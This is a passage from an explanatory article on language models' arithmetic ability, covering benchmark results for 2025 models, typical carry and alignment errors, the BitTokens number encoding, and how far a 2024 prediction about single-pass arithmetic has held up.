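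The model must also choose the right question for a program to answer. A program that compares decimals will correctly report that 9.11 is smaller than 9.8, but one that compares software versions will put 9.11 after 9.8. Choosing the right numbers can be even harder. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study in which adding an irrelevant number to word problems lowered some models' performance by up to 65 per cent. A calculator would not have helped a model that included the irrelevant number in its calculation.

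Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested copying separately from arithmetic. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The procedure took 196 tool calls, and programs did all the arithmetic. The model only had to make the calls in order and copy four large numbers from one round to the next.

It produced a code in 34 runs and got it right in 21 of them, or 62 per cent. In another 71 runs it produced no code, because it got stuck in a loop, it stopped early or the researchers aborted the run. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to 20 per cent. Under the independence assumption, the two rates correspond to per-call accuracies of about 99.8 and 99.2 per cent. These are preliminary counts from a small company, so they are a rough guide at best. The success rate collapsed when Pai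 and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from the text it received, which suggests that the model was using that reasoning as working memory.

In a harder version, they replaced the programs with a second copy of the model, ran each calculation three times and took the majority answer. If each attempt is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3 per cent of the time. Voting helps much less when a model tends to repeat the same mistake, as it might with certain carries.

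### How the models of 2025 perform

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) give the best comparison of the same models with and without written steps, in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They tested eight leading models on 500 problems of each type, with numbers of up to about 15 significant digits, including decimals and negative numbers. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right with the least and the most reasoning each model's settings allowed.

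| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest of 2–5 numbers | 98.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 99.8% → 99.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% → 98.4% | 82.2% → 91.0% | 74.6% → 92.4% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% → 97.8% | 20.6% → 42.2% | 20.2% → 63.6% |
| Division | 6.6% → 91.4% | 21.8% → 48.0% | 16.4% → 54.0% |

On the lowest setting, GPT-5 produced about 21 tokens per problem, little more than the answer in the required format. Gemini produced about 100, so it probably did some working. None of these figures measures a single forward pass, because a long answer takes several tokens and therefore several passes. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not verify that the commercial ones complied, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

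Comparing numbers is close to solved on this test, even with little or no written reasoning. The lists included numbers of different lengths that shared their first digits, so a model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers should have failed on many of them. But the results don't list pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 separately, and some of GPT-5's six mistakes in 500 could be that error. Bie and colleagues cite a user's 2025 complaint that the chat version of GPT-5 could not solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, which has the same pattern of digits. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a review from August 2026, still calls the 9.11 error one of the most pervasive, but for large models that now looks out of date.

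Multiplication without written steps was still poor, but GPT-5's wrong answers were not random. Kreitner and colleagues also scored answers by roughly how many digits were correct before the first error. Together with the share of exact answers, that score implies that GPT-5's wrong products had about three correct leading digits on average, and its wrong sums about eleven. Rules for the rough size of a product would produce this pattern, but so would a left-to-right procedure that broke down early. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* mentions a more telling result from 2024, in which models found the first digit of a product more easily than the last. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so anyone using the school method would find it first.

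More reasoning made errors rarer but not always smaller. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong sums had nearly all 15 digits right on the low reasoning setting and about 11 right on the high one. A mistake in one written step can make every later step wrong, while a direct answer may be wrong only in its last digit.

Bie and colleagues tested longer additions, using numbers of 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share wrong at 20 digits. A reasoning model asked for just the answer can still work in hidden text first, and the researchers do not report the settings, so these results can't be placed at either end of the table above.

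Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. The models misjudged a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10, or they misaligned the numbers, adding them as if one had been shifted a few places. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the length of one of their number tokens, and GPT-5 did better when the numbers' length in digits was a multiple of three. How the tokeniser splits a number evidently still affects the result in these models.

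### A new code for numbers

Kreitner and colleagues also tested the architectural half of the 2024 prediction, though only on small networks. Their method, BitTokens, turns every number into a single token, represented by the 64 binary digits that ordinary computers use for decimals. They trained six-layer networks with 117 million parameters on arithmetic, comparisons and web text, changing only how the networks received and produced numbers.

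| How the network represents numbers | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of up to three digits | 93% | 29% | 38% |
| One token per digit | 96% | 78% | 51% |
| A set of angles (FoNE) | 77% | 16% | 14% |
| BitTokens | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A network with BitTokens produces the whole number in one forward pass. A six-layer network can multiply long numbers this way, which suggests that GPT-5's failures without written steps don't come from having too few layers. The network was trained on 30 million examples of each task, a tiny fraction of the possible problems, so memorised answers can't explain its scores. The researchers did not examine the network's internal computation, so its method could be an algorithm or an unusually reliable set of rules.

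Without a curriculum that moved from easy problems to hard ones, the BitTokens score for multiplication, measured by leading digits, fell from 99 to 39 per cent.

The low scores for angles may help to explain how larger models handle multiplication. Angles make addition simple, but Kreitner and colleagues argue that they don't simplify multiplication, because the network first has to convert them back into digits. Models like GPT-J, which seem to store numbers partly as angles, may find multiplication harder than addition for this reason, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

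Using several forward passes still helped on longer calculations. When the researchers trained networks only to find the average of a list, the network that used one token per digit scored 97 per cent, measured by leading digits, while the one that used BitTokens scored 53 per cent. They attribute the difference to the extra passes, which let the network refine its answer one digit at a time.

### Research mathematics and the 2024 prediction

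OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, gives a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro, from the previous year, solved 13 per cent of the problems under the test's usual set-up, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Astra's score counts final answers, which a model reaches after a great deal of written reasoning, so it doesn't show that Astra adds or multiplies by an algorithm in a single pass. In related earlier runs that Epoch AI describes, models could also search the web and run code. If Astra had similar tools, it could have solved every problem without multiplying two long numbers itself. To find out whether its single-pass arithmetic has changed, researchers would have to test it on problems with one-token answers, allow no written steps, and examine its neurons to see how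 it gets the answers.

Using heuristics in a single pass doesn't limit what the whole system can do. Column addition never requires a total larger than 9 + 9 + 1 at each step, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got every sum of two numbers below 100 right by combining lookups and rough estimates. If the model gets each small sum right and copies the carries correctly, its written working follows an algorithm, whatever rules the network uses within a step. Writing out the steps takes more time and computation. A pocket calculator multiplies instantly, while GPT-5 with the most reasoning used an average of 8,749 tokens on each multiplication.

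Nikankin and colleagues' prediction was therefore partly right, since training did change. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found that leading models from December 2023 usually answered its true-or-false questions with a single word, while those from 2024 wrote about a hundred times as many tokens without being asked to. The researchers conclude that developers had built step-by-step reasoning into the models through training or hidden prompts. OpenAI likewise attributes Astra partly to "big bets" on pre-training and reinforcement learning.

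GPT-5 made the largest gain in the arithmetic tests, from 14 to 98 per cent on multiplication, when the researchers changed only its reasoning setting, so the gain did not require a new architecture. The prediction has held up better for arithmetic without written steps. Models from 2025 still multiplied long numbers badly without them, and the small networks that did it well needed both a new way of representing numbers and carefully ordered training.
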